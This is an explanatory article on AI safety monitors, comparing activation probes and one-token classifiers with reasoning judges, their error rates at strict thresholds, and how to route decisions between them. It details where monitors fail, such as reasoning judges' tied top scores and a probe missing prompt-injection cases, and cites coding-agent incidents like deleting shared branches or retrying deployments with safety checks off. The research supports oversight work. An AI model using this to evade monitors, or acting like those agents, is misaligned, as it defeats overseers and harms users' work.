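# Dividing decisions between fast scorers and reasoning judges in AI monitoring

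## What fast scorers and reasoning judges do, and how their errors are measured

Companies that offer AI models to the public usually also run automated monitors. A monitor reads a model's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity and decides whether to allow something, block it or pass it on for a closer look. There are two broad kinds. A fast scorer gives a number or a one-word verdict almost at once. A reasoning judge is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The judge is far more expensive per check, and the two make different errors at the same settings, so a developer who runs both has to choose which decisions each one makes.

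Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of the decisions AI monitoring involves. A user asked a coding agent (a language model that runs commands on a computer) to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. But the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Someone or something has to allow or block the command before it runs. A person could do it, but people who approve commands all day tend to stop reading them. Users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

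### Two ways to check a command

The cheapest fast scorer is an activation probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ is the squeezing function. For the branch deletion, the input would be the agent's activations as it writes the command, and the output would be a score, such as 0.97, without reasons.

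Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate the computation needed for a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, and each activation needs one multiplication and one addition, so the probe takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377 thousand operations per token. A small separate classifier, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 4B, needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is about 21,000 times as many. The probe saves this computation only if the larger model is already running for another purpose, because the probe reuses that model's activations. Other teams' estimates vary with the language model they compare against. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, put the gap at over 10,000 times, and McKenzie, Pawar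 and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, put it at about a million.

Another common fast scorer is a language model that reads a command and its context and answers "yes" or "no" in a single token, as the first filter in Claude Code's auto mode does. This is quick because a model can read a whole prompt in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a one-token guard designed to answer 90% of calls in under 100 milliseconds. About 93% of what that guard reads is a preamble shared between calls.

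A reasoning judge takes more input than a fast scorer and produces more output. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one such model, which takes a written policy and the content to check, and returns a chain of reasoning and a conclusion. Given the branch deletion and a policy against destroying shared work without clear permission, the judge might write that the user never mentioned the remote server, and then block the deletion. Developers can change the policy by editing its text, without retraining the model. However, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform the reasoning model, and that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. The company uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal judge checks.

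Most of a reasoning judge's delay comes from generating text. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, timed two 8-billion-parameter safety classifiers. Llama Guard 3, which writes about 3 tokens, took 29 milliseconds per input, while GuardReasoner, which writes about 285, took 792. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, timed nearly the same pair on their own set-up and got 111 and 4,408 milliseconds. The absolute times depend heavily on how one runs the models, but reasoning multiplied the delay by 27 in the first measurement and 40 in the second. The gap can be wider for guards that also read images. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports about 10 seconds per verdict with reasoning and 68 milliseconds without.

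### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A score is not yet a decision. The developer picks a threshold, and the monitor flags whatever scores above it. This works for reasoning judges too. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, let the model finish its reasoning, appended the opening of the answer, and read off the probabilities that the model gave to "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word. (A judge that returns a bare verdict has no threshold to move.)

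The table below has ten commands. The four harmful ones come from Anthropic's incident log, and the scores are invented.

| Command | Harmful? | Fast scorer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete remote branches that match a pattern | yes | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Retry a deployment with its safety check off | yes | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Search configuration files for other credentials | yes | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Upload a script to an outside sharing site | yes | 0.25 | 0.80 |
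| Install a package the project already lists | no | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Push to the session's own working branch | no | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Fetch a page of documentation | no | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Run the code formatter | no | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Delete a scratch folder the agent made | no | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| List the branches | no | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the fast scorer flags three of the four harmful commands, so its recall, or true positive rate, is 75%, and its false negative rate (FNR), the share of harmful commands it misses, is 25%. It also flags one of the six harmless commands, the package installation, so its false positive rate (FPR) is 17%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm but reduces recall to 50%. At a threshold of 0.24, recall reaches 100%, but the scorer also flags half of the harmless commands.

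Each of these settings is an operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against FPR across all thresholds. Strict settings, which raise few false alarms, are on the left of the plot, and loose ones are on the right.

The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes the whole plot in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one harmful and one harmless input. The fast scorer and the judge each rank 20 of them correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.83.

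A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of harm only if the scorer is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of commands with scores near 0.7 are harmful. Calibration is separate from ranking. Halving all of the fast scorer's scores would leave its ROC curve unchanged but change what the scores mean as probabilities. A monitor with an excellent area under the ROC curve may therefore be least certain at 0.2 or 0.9 rather than at 0.5. McKenzie and colleagues ran into this with their probes, so when they wanted the inputs on which a probe was least sure, they took those nearest its median score.

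### Why rare harm calls for strict thresholds

Whether an FPR of 1% is good depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. Suppose that 1 command in 1,000 is harmful and that a monitor has 90% recall at 1% FPR. Out of 100,000 commands, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 90 of them. The other 99,900 are harmless and it flags 1% of those, which is 999. So it raises 1,089 flags, of which 90 are real: about 8%. In general,

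share of flags that are real = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × FPR)

Perfect recall would lift the share only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the FPR to 0.1% would lift it to 47%.

Developers set their systems to keep false alarms rare. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that their production system flagged 0.05% of real traffic over a month. That figure includes any correct flags, so the FPR on that traffic was at most about 0.05%, a twentieth of the 1% that researchers often use as their strict test.

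False alarms are a bigger problem with agents, because one task can involve dozens of checks. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that if the checks err independently, a 5% false alarm rate per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks. The errors may well not be independent, and without that assumption the chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. The rate per check is therefore not enough to determine how often a monitor will interrupt a harmless task.

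### What the whole-curve area leaves out

The part of the ROC curve below 1% FPR takes up one hundredth of the plot's width, so a monitor that caught nothing there and everything beyond it would still have an area under the curve of 0.99. In the table, the fast scorer and the judge have equal areas, but which one catches more harmful commands depends on the threshold. If the developer tolerates no false alarms, the fast scorer catches two of the four harmful commands and the judge catches none, because the judge's highest score belongs to a harmless command. If the developer allows one false alarm, the judge catches all four and the fast scorer catches three.

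Real monitors show the gap as well. Gao tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which instructions planted in an agent's reading matter try to hijack it. The probe's area was 0.92. At the threshold that Gao had fixed in advance for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt. The zero needs some caution: the area counts single attempts while the alarm rate counts cases of ten attempts each, and 38 cases was two short of the minimum that Gao had set beforehand. A side experiment on another dataset is in some ways more telling. There Gao trained a probe specifically for the strict end of the curve. Its area fell from 0.934 to 0.918, yet at the threshold meant for 10% false alarms its recall rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms than before. (The same trick failed at 5%.)

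The simplest remedy is to report recall at a 1% false positive rate, which is the recall that remains when the threshold is strict enough to flag at most 1% of harmless test cases. By this measure, the best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%, although the probes had performed about as well as medium-sized language models when measured by area under the ROC curve. The language models wrote no reasoning either, so the result compares two kinds of fast scorer and doesn't measure how reasoning judges perform.

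Recall at a single FPR is unstable, though. With 1,000 harmless test cases, the 1% threshold depends on the ten or so that score highest, and a couple of wrong labels among them can shift it. Gao gives a formula for the fewest independent harmless cases needed to certify any threshold at all with 95% confidence. The formula gives 59 cases for a 5% FPR and 299 for 1%.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, use a compromise, the log-scaled area. They plot recall against the logarithm of the FPR, from 0.1% to 10%, and take the area under that:

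log-scaled area ∝ ∫ recall(f) · df/f, for f from 0.001 to 0.1

Each tenfold step in FPR now has equal weight, so the stretch from 0.1% to 1% makes up half the total, compared with 9% on an ordinary axis. The result is steadier than recall at one point and still emphasizes settings that a developer might use. But it is an average, so two monitors with equal log-scaled areas can still differ at the one threshold that matters.

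### Two meanings of "region"

To say that a monitor is better "in some region" can mean two different things, and they are easy to confuse.

"Region" can refer to a stretch of the ROC curve or to a range of the fast scorer's scores. In the first sense, saying that fast scorers do better in the strict region means that a fast scorer would catch more harmful inputs than a reasoning judge if one monitor had to decide all the traffic and could flag only a tiny share of harmless inputs. Chegini and colleagues make this sort of comparison when they report that reasoning can lower recall at strict thresholds. In the second sense, a region is a particular set of inputs. Kramár and colleagues use such regions to divide the work. Their system uses the probe's decision when its score is very high or very low, and a language model decides the inputs in between.

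A system that must run at a strict FPR can still leave most decisions to the judge, even if the fast scorer is the better monitor at that FPR. Suppose that, for the commands in the table, the fast scorer blocks everything it scores above 0.8, allows everything below 0.2, and sends the rest to the judge, which uses a threshold of 0.5. The fast scorer then blocks the branch deletion and the unchecked deployment, and allows the scratch folder and the branch listing. The judge receives the other six commands, blocks the two harmful ones and allows the other four. Together the monitors catch all four harmful commands with no false alarms, whereas the judge on its own would have caught none if no false alarms were allowed.

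The judge's one bad mistake is to block the scratch folder command, but in the pair the fast scorer clears that command first, so the judge never sees it. If the fast scorer had given it 0.50, the judge would have blocked it, and the pair would have done no better than the judge alone. The fast scorer would still have caught two of the four harmful commands with no false alarms, so comparing the two monitors at the strict end would have given the same result. An ROC curve shows how many harmful and harmless inputs score above each threshold, but not which ones. To find out which monitor should decide the middle scores, a developer has to run both on those inputs and compare the results.

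## How reasoning changes a monitor's errors at strict and loose thresholds

A judge that reasons before it answers usually gets more cases right than the same judge answering at once, but at strict thresholds it can catch far fewer harmful cases. The main evidence comes from Chegini and colleagues at Apple, who ran the same models both ways. In October 2025 they wrote in their paper's title that reasoning "can hurt" recall. They changed this to "hurts" in the March 2026 conference version, although the results contain some clear exceptions.

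### The same models with and without reasoning

The team tested two tasks. In safety classification, a model labels a user's prompt, or another model's response, as safe or unsafe. In hallucination detection, it takes a question, a source text and an answer, and labels whether the source supports the answer. The second task doesn't involve harm, but like the first, it requires catching bad cases (here, unsupported answers) while limiting false alarms. The team used nine safety datasets and six hallucination datasets.

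Eight of the models were off-the-shelf: five general-purpose Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and three models that reason by default (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a version of DeepSeek-R1). Three more had extra training for the task. One was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the team trained on GuardReasoner's safety data, and the other two were hallucination detectors called Lynx.

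With reasoning on, the score comes from the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" once the model has finished reasoning. With reasoning off, the researchers read the same two probabilities straight after the prompt. (For the models that reason by default, they turned reasoning off by inserting an empty block where the thinking would go.) They then rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one:

score = P(Unsafe) ÷ (P(Safe) + P(Unsafe))

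The starkest result is for the fine-tuned safety classifier, where reasoning raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% but cut recall at 1% FPR from 40.0% to 13.8%. The table shows these and some other averages in percent, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 3% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned, safety | 76.9 → 80.6 | 40.0 → 13.8 | 54.8 → 32.2 | 62.6 → 46.0 |
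| Llama 8B, off the shelf, safety | 80.0 → 77.7 | 31.8 → 29.5 | 49.3 → 44.2 | 57.4 → 55.1 |
| Qwen 14B, safety | 79.4 → 81.9 | 32.6 → 30.4 | 53.5 → 50.3 | 62.3 → 59.7 |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.4 → 80.6 | 31.7 → 8.1 | 52.2 → 27.3 | 59.1 → 40.2 |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 81.4 → 85.8 | 51.8 → 39.2 | 61.6 → 62.0 | 65.6 → 69.1 |
| Lynx 8B, hallucination | 71.9 → 83.0 | 46.5 → 35.4 | 53.8 → 53.0 | 59.0 → 60.5 |

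At 1% FPR, reasoning lowered recall in all 19 of the study's averages (eight off-the-shelf models on two tasks, and three fine-tuned models on one task each). The loss varied widely. QwQ-32B lost 24 points on safety, while the off-the-shelf Llama 8B and Qwen 14B lost only about two. Fine-tuning widened Llama's gap by raising its recall without reasoning by 8 points and lowering its recall with reasoning by 16. The headline figure, a nearly threefold loss, describes only this fine-tuned Llama.

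The two tasks also differ at loose thresholds. On hallucination detection, recall with reasoning matches recall without it by about 3% FPR and exceeds it at higher FPRs. At 15% FPR, QwQ-32B catches 85% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 77% without. On safety, the recall curves with and without reasoning mostly converge. Chegini and colleagues report safety recall at 15% FPR for the five general-purpose models, and reasoning improves it for none of them.

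Reasoning can raise accuracy on safety without improving recall at any of these rates, because accuracy depends on where the default threshold of 0.5 falls. On a test set from OpenAI, the fine-tuned classifier ranked inputs better without reasoning (AUROC 0.950) than with it (0.921), but its accuracy was only 67% without reasoning, compared with 81% with it. Accuracy that low despite such good ranking means the threshold is in the wrong place. A developer could probably recover much of the lost accuracy by moving it, without adding computation to each check.

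On some of the hallucination data, reasoning improves the judge's overall ranking, not just its results at certain thresholds. On DROP, where questions take several steps to work out from a passage, QwQ-32B's AUROC rose from 0.58 without reasoning, barely better than chance, to 0.83 with it. On questions about financial documents, it rose from 0.68 to 0.92. Reasoning seems to improve the ranking most when the judge has to work something out.

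### How a judge becomes certain of its mistakes

To find out why recall falls, Chegini and colleagues cut the model's reasoning off after each token and read the score at that point. In one example, Llama 8B's estimate of the chance that a harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% over the course of its reasoning. When they averaged the scores over all the false alarms for several models, they found the same steady climb on both tasks.

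This happens because a language model predicts each word from the words before it, including its own. Once a judge has written a paragraph about why a prompt might be dangerous, "Unsafe" is almost the only likely verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes this as sharpening, in which the model settles on one line of reasoning and its initial uncertainty disappears.

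The average increase in score partly reflects how the researchers chose the cases. A false alarm at the default threshold is a harmless input that ended above 0.5, so selecting false alarms tends to pick out scores that went up. The selection doesn't explain why the scores ended near 1 rather than at, say, 0.6. With reasoning on, most of the fine-tuned classifier's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when it was wrong. More of its scores were between 0.3 and 0.7 with reasoning off.

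Extreme scores are a problem only when mistaken flags get scores as extreme as correct ones, because then no threshold can separate the two. Otherwise they do no harm, since the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores.

Suppose a reasoning judge checks 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless inputs. It gives its top score to 80 of the harmful inputs and 20 of the harmless ones, and scores everything else near zero. The judge is accurate, with 96% of its verdicts correct. If the developer flags every input with the top score, recall is 80% and the FPR is 2%.

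Now the developer decides to allow an FPR of at most 1%, or ten false alarms. No threshold can flag ten of the 20 mistakes and leave the other ten, because they all have the same score. The only stricter threshold is one above the top score, which flags nothing and leaves a recall of zero. Alternatively, the developer could flag a random half of the tied inputs. That would catch about 40 harmful inputs with about ten false alarms, for a recall of 40%. For any limit up to 2%, random tie-breaking gives

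recall = 80% × (FPR limit ÷ 2%)

so at a limit of 0.1% the judge would catch only 4%. A fast scorer with more gradual scores might catch 55 harmful inputs with ten false alarms and need 60 false alarms to catch 80. It would be the better monitor at 1% FPR and the worse one at 2%.

Scores don't have to tie exactly for this to happen. It also happens when the wrong flags are scattered at random among the correct ones, and some of the study's figures look very much like that. On BeaverTails, a set of model responses, QwQ-32B with reasoning caught 81.7% of unsafe responses at the default threshold, with an FPR of 17.3%. If its flags were ranked at random, recall would be 4.7% at 1% FPR, 14.2% at 3% and 23.6% at 5%. The measured values were 5.0%, 16.8% and 20.8%, so above the default threshold the judge's score carried almost no information about which flags were right. Without reasoning, the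 same model caught 20.8%, 48.8% and 58.2% at the same FPRs.

Some ties come only from rounding. A program that keeps four decimals, for example, stores scores of 0.99996 and 0.99999 both as 1. Developers can avoid this by storing the logarithm of the odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is about 10.1 for the first score and 11.5 for the second. This preserves the scores' order, but it can't restore an order that the reasoning has erased.

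Reasoning judges may still raise far fewer false alarms at their default settings than judges that don't reason. On the safety data, the off-the-shelf Llama 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe inputs without reasoning. Reasoning cleared 705 of these and added 63 new false alarms. (Claude Code's auto mode relies on this effect, since its judge reasons only about commands that a one-token filter has flagged.) But a stricter threshold can't remove the false alarms that remain after reasoning.

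### Why CovidQA is an exception

On CovidQA, a set of questions and answers about Covid-19, reasoning helps even at 1% FPR. QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and only 26.6% without. Chegini and colleagues attribute the gain to the very low number of false alarms. At the default threshold, the reasoning judge wrongly flagged only 2.4% of supported answers. To meet the 1% limit, it therefore has to drop a little over half of its false alarms, compared with 94% on BeaverTails. Its scores must also have ranked the flagged answers fairly well, because a random order would have given a recall of only 38%.

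The same thing happened with K2-Think (79.6% with reasoning, 44.0% without) and DeepSeek-R1 (79.4% and 36.2%). For Lynx 8B, the result depended heavily on the FPR limit. It flagged 4.2% of supported answers at its default threshold. With reasoning, it caught less at 1% FPR (57.4%, against 68.8% without) but much more at 3% (93.6%, against 75.0%).

This suggests that developers can roughly predict whether reasoning will help by running the reasoning judge at its default threshold on labelled harmless inputs and comparing its FPR with the limit they have to meet. If the FPR is already near the limit, reasoning may well help. If it is ten or twenty times too high, as it was on most of the safety sets, the judge probably can't meet the limit without losing most of its recall.

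### Asking the judge how sure it is

Many developers can't or don't read token probabilities, and instead ask the judge for a confidence score. Chegini and colleagues compared the two methods on QwQ-32B, using a prompt that asked for a classification and a confidence between 0 and 100. The table gives average recall on the safety data at 1% FPR.

| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
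| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning lowers recall for token scores and raises it for stated confidence, so the two have similar recall with reasoning on. Stated confidence was better on three of the nine sets, but it caught nothing on four sets with reasoning and on five without. The two kinds of score rank inputs similarly (their rank correlation is above 0.8 on average), so the problem is mostly ties. When a judge gives hundreds of inputs a confidence of 95, the developer can't use the score to choose among them.

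In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the confidence figures from models without reasoning were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. That may be why reasoning helps stated confidence, since finer numbers produce fewer ties.

Some judges use an even coarser scale. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a judge that screens prompts for public-service chatbots in Singapore. It returns a verdict with high, medium or low confidence, which the developers convert into one of six scores from 0 to 1, so it has at most six useful thresholds. In a test on 770 harmless prompts and 159 attacks, it caught 87% of the attacks at the default threshold. Its reported precision implies about 30 false alarms, or an FPR of 4%. If most of those false alarms were at high confidence, no threshold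 would bring the FPR below 1% and still catch any attacks.

A yes-or-no verdict is the coarsest score a judge can give. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares judges' verdicts on mathematics problems with the probabilities they gave to "yes". For Qwen2.5, the verdict had an AUROC of 0.58 and the probability had one of 0.87, although both came from the same judgment. So before concluding that a reasoning judge is worse than a probe, one should check that the comparison uses the judge's probability rather than its verdict.

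Chegini and colleagues also told the judge to answer "Unsafe" only if it was at least 60% certain, and used higher figures, up to 99%, in other runs. With reasoning on, asking for 90% certainty raised recall at 1% FPR on ToxicChat, a set of user prompts, from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction made less difference with reasoning off, but scores were still higher overall than with reasoning on.

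The prompt can apparently change recall a lot. When it reasoned, QwQ-32B had an average recall of 8.1% with the ordinary prompt and 16.8% with the one that also asked the model to state its confidence, even though the researchers used the token score in both cases. The exact size of the loss from reasoning is therefore hard to determine.

### Averaging several judgments

Models make somewhat different mistakes with and without reasoning, so Chegini and colleagues averaged the scores from the two modes with equal weight. On CovidQA, QwQ-32B's averaged scores caught 79.2% at a 1% false positive rate, more than either mode alone. If a harmless answer scores 0.99 with reasoning and 0.30 without, its average is about 0.65, which ranks it below answers that score high in both modes.

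The benefit is less clear on safety. For Qwen 14B, averaging gave a recall of 33.9% at 1% FPR, compared with 32.6% without reasoning, but for Qwen 32B it gave 33.0%, compared with 36.1%. Averaging also means running the reasoning judge on every input, so it saves no money. A developer who only needs high recall at a strict limit might do as well with a large model that answers at once. (The prompted language models that beat probes at 1% FPR in McKenzie and colleagues' tests worked this way.)

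Another option is to run the reasoning judge several times on the same input. Each run follows one line of reasoning, r, and produces a score that depends on it. What the developer would like to know is the average over all the lines of reasoning that the judge might have followed:

P(harmful | input) = average over r of P(harmful | input, r)

Each run contributes one score to this average. If seven of ten runs score near 1 and three score near 0, the average is about 0.7, which gives the developer much more information than any single run.

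Wang and colleagues provide indirect support for this. They studied judges that rate the quality of responses from 1 to 9, and compared using the most probable rating with using the probability-weighted average. For example, a judge might give response A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and response B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most probable rating is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. Ties explained most of the difference. For Llama 8B, the most probable ratings tied 35% of the time, and averaging was 69% accurate on those ties, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

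Reasoning made averaging a judge's ratings less useful because the ratings varied little. When GPT-4o rated each response separately on one benchmark, the standard deviation of its ratings was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. With averaged numerical ratings, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. However, the smaller models did better with reasoning when they chose directly between two responses. The study didn't test averages over many reasoning runs, and it measured preferences between responses, not the detection of rare harm.

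*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that majority voting over repeated judgments improved judges in both domains it covers, with larger gains on coding agents. For monitoring, it would make sense to keep the share of votes as a score instead of reducing it to a majority verdict.

Repeated runs can only help where they disagree, and they may not disagree often. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, re-ran a safety guard's reasoning and found that the verdict changed on about 5% of inputs. In the example above, that would be 55 of the 1,100 inputs, enough to include all 20 false alarms. Averaging could solve much of the problem if the changes include most of the false alarms, but it will leave them with top scores if the judge makes the same mistakes every time. A developer could check by re-running the judge on its own false alarms,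 which are few enough that this would take little compute.

### Whether reasoning changes the verdict at all

If the verdict rarely depends on which reasoning the judge writes, it may be fixed before the reasoning begins. Na tested this with a probe on the guard's activations at early, middle and late points in the reasoning. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 at both the start and the end.

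Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found something similar in a larger study. They studied whether reasoning models refuse or comply with requests, so their results concern models' own behaviour, not their verdicts as monitors. They used four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless ones. A linear probe on the activations at the first thinking token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. The word itself predicted almost nothing.

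Ri and colleagues then cut the thinking off at various points and generated eight answers from each. Disagreement among the eight can be measured as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of answers that are refusals. This is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly, and its average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the thinking. Turning thinking on left the outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where the outcome changed, three of the models became more compliant and the fourth became more likely to refuse. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones.

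The thinking still often looks like deliberation. In 15% to 34% of the traces, the text swung between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance. The researchers generated 100 answers from just before each swing and 100 from just after it. Between 71% and 92% of the swings made no statistically significant difference to the answers.

This fits part of what Chegini and colleagues saw. If a judge's reasoning mostly supports its initial leaning, it will add confidence without adding much information, and will do so as much for wrong verdicts as for correct ones. But this can't explain all the results, because Llama 8B's reasoning reversed 705 of 1,095 false alarms, and in the example that began at 9% it turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Training may explain the difference. Unlike an off-the-shelf model, Na's guard learned from reasoning that people or models had written to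 support a known label, which could teach it to justify a verdict more than to question it.

### Replications, contrary results and newer models

The models in the main study all date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest has only 70 billion parameters. There seems to be no public test that compares a leading 2026 model with and without reasoning at 1% FPR.

The closest replications also use small models. Na compared GuardReasoner with a 395-million-parameter classifier that writes no reasoning. At 1% FPR, the classifier caught 44.8% of harmful inputs and GuardReasoner caught 10.1%. The two models have different architectures, so reasoning may not be the cause of the gap. Na also ran a controlled comparison, training the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model once with reasoning and once without. Their F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flags that are correct, were practically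 equal (81.35 with reasoning, 81.42 without). This comparison didn't cover strict thresholds.

For guards that also read images, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were practically zero or one, and that it kept only about a tenth of its recall at 1% FPR. This is another study by Na, on a guard from the same family, so it is weaker confirmation than an independent test. The reasoning guard still had the better average F1 on users' prompts (78.7 against 75.9), mostly because of its lead on images, but the fast guard was slightly ahead on models' responses.

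Le and colleagues tested newer commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as judges of prompt attacks. Turning on the models' built-in thinking never improved F1, which was measured at the default threshold. Even the judges without built-in thinking had to draft a verdict and critique it before deciding, so the result suggests that more reasoning doesn't help a judge that already reasons a little, but it doesn't show whether some reasoning is better than none.

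Other work favors keeping the reasoning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had judges give a verdict without first writing their usual explanation. Most became less consistent, and Qwen3-30B became much less consistent on the harder questions, although a few of the strongest models stayed about as consistent or improved. A judge that contradicts itself is hard to rely on at any threshold, so a developer who turns off reasoning to gain recall at 1% FPR should also check consistency.

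Studies have reached different conclusions about whether reasoning makes models overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, was worse calibrated than simpler models on questions from prediction markets. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes a point beyond which more reasoning raises confidence faster than accuracy. This pattern appeared in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the evidence for a 70-billion-parameter model was incomplete. By contrast, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that stated confidence tracked accuracy more closely in reasoning models than in others.

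These results bear only indirectly on monitoring, because a badly calibrated judge can still rank its flags in the right order. Whether confidence rises more for correct verdicts than for mistakes is more relevant. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method for training models on question answering. After training, the models' confidence rose considerably more on questions they went on to get right, and in some examples it fell when they were wrong. If the method carried over to safety judges, their mistakes would no longer get the same top scores as their correct flags.

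A monitor might also leave the judge's reasoning unchanged and take the score from its activations. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) looked for errors in the work of Qwen3-4B, a small model with a thinking mode. A common warning sign of error is high entropy, which means that the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. In thinking mode this sign reversed. Entropy was lower when the model was making an error, and its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.31, worse than chance. A probe on the activations detected errors about equally well in both modes, with AUROCs within 0.004 of each other. A reasoning judge may therefore express certainty while its activations still show that something is wrong, and a probe on those activations could supply the gradual score that its final answer lacks. However, the study tested only one small model, on solving problems rather than as a safety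 judge.

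## Whether the two monitors make different mistakes

Choosing between the verdicts of a fast scorer and a reasoning judge can be more accurate than using the better monitor alone only if the weaker monitor is right in some cases that the better one gets wrong. If the judge is right wherever the fast scorer is right, letting the fast scorer decide a case either changes nothing or adds an error. Such a pair may still be worth running because it costs less than using the judge alone.

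### Counting who is right on which cases

The direct test is to run both monitors on the same labelled cases and count how often both are right, only one is, or neither is. For the ten commands in the first section, with both thresholds at 0.5, the fast scorer and the judge are both right on seven. Only the judge is right on the upload and the package installation, and only the fast scorer is right on the scratch folder. A perfect router, which always picks a correct monitor when there is one, would get all ten right, while the judge alone gets nine.

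The best possible gain from routing is therefore the share of cases on which only the less accurate monitor is right. For yes-or-no verdicts, a developer can also get it from the two accuracies and the rate of disagreement:

best gain = (disagreement rate − accuracy gap) ÷ 2

In the example, the monitors disagree on 30% of commands and their accuracies differ by 10 points, so the largest possible gain is 10 points. A high disagreement rate means little on its own, because a monitor that is simply worse will also disagree often with the better one.

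Anthropic published an extreme case in August 2026, in which the second reviewer was a person. The company hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode judged the same commands.

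| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 89.0% of the commands and the testers caught 13.6%. A perfect router would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so adding the person could gain at most 0.6 percentage points. The two disagreed on 77% of commands, but nearly always because the person had missed something. (Six is a small count, and sampling error alone would allow a gain of anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.2 points.)

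People are slower and costlier than any automated monitor, so taking more time or money doesn't make a reviewer complementary. But the testers in this study worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and had to click through a stream of routine prompts. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Someone who saw only the few commands that a classifier was unsure about might do much better. The study also used only dangerous commands, so a second table, for harmless commands, would be needed to tell whether people would have corrected the classifier's false alarms.

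### Measuring the overlap

The simplest measure of how far two monitors' errors overlap is a conditional error rate, which is how often one monitor errs on the cases that the other gets wrong. The testers missed 86% of all the dangerous commands and 95% of those that the classifier missed (110 of 116), so the commands that got past the classifier were harder for people too. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of six. The gain would still have been at most 1.5 points, because the testers caught so few commands overall.

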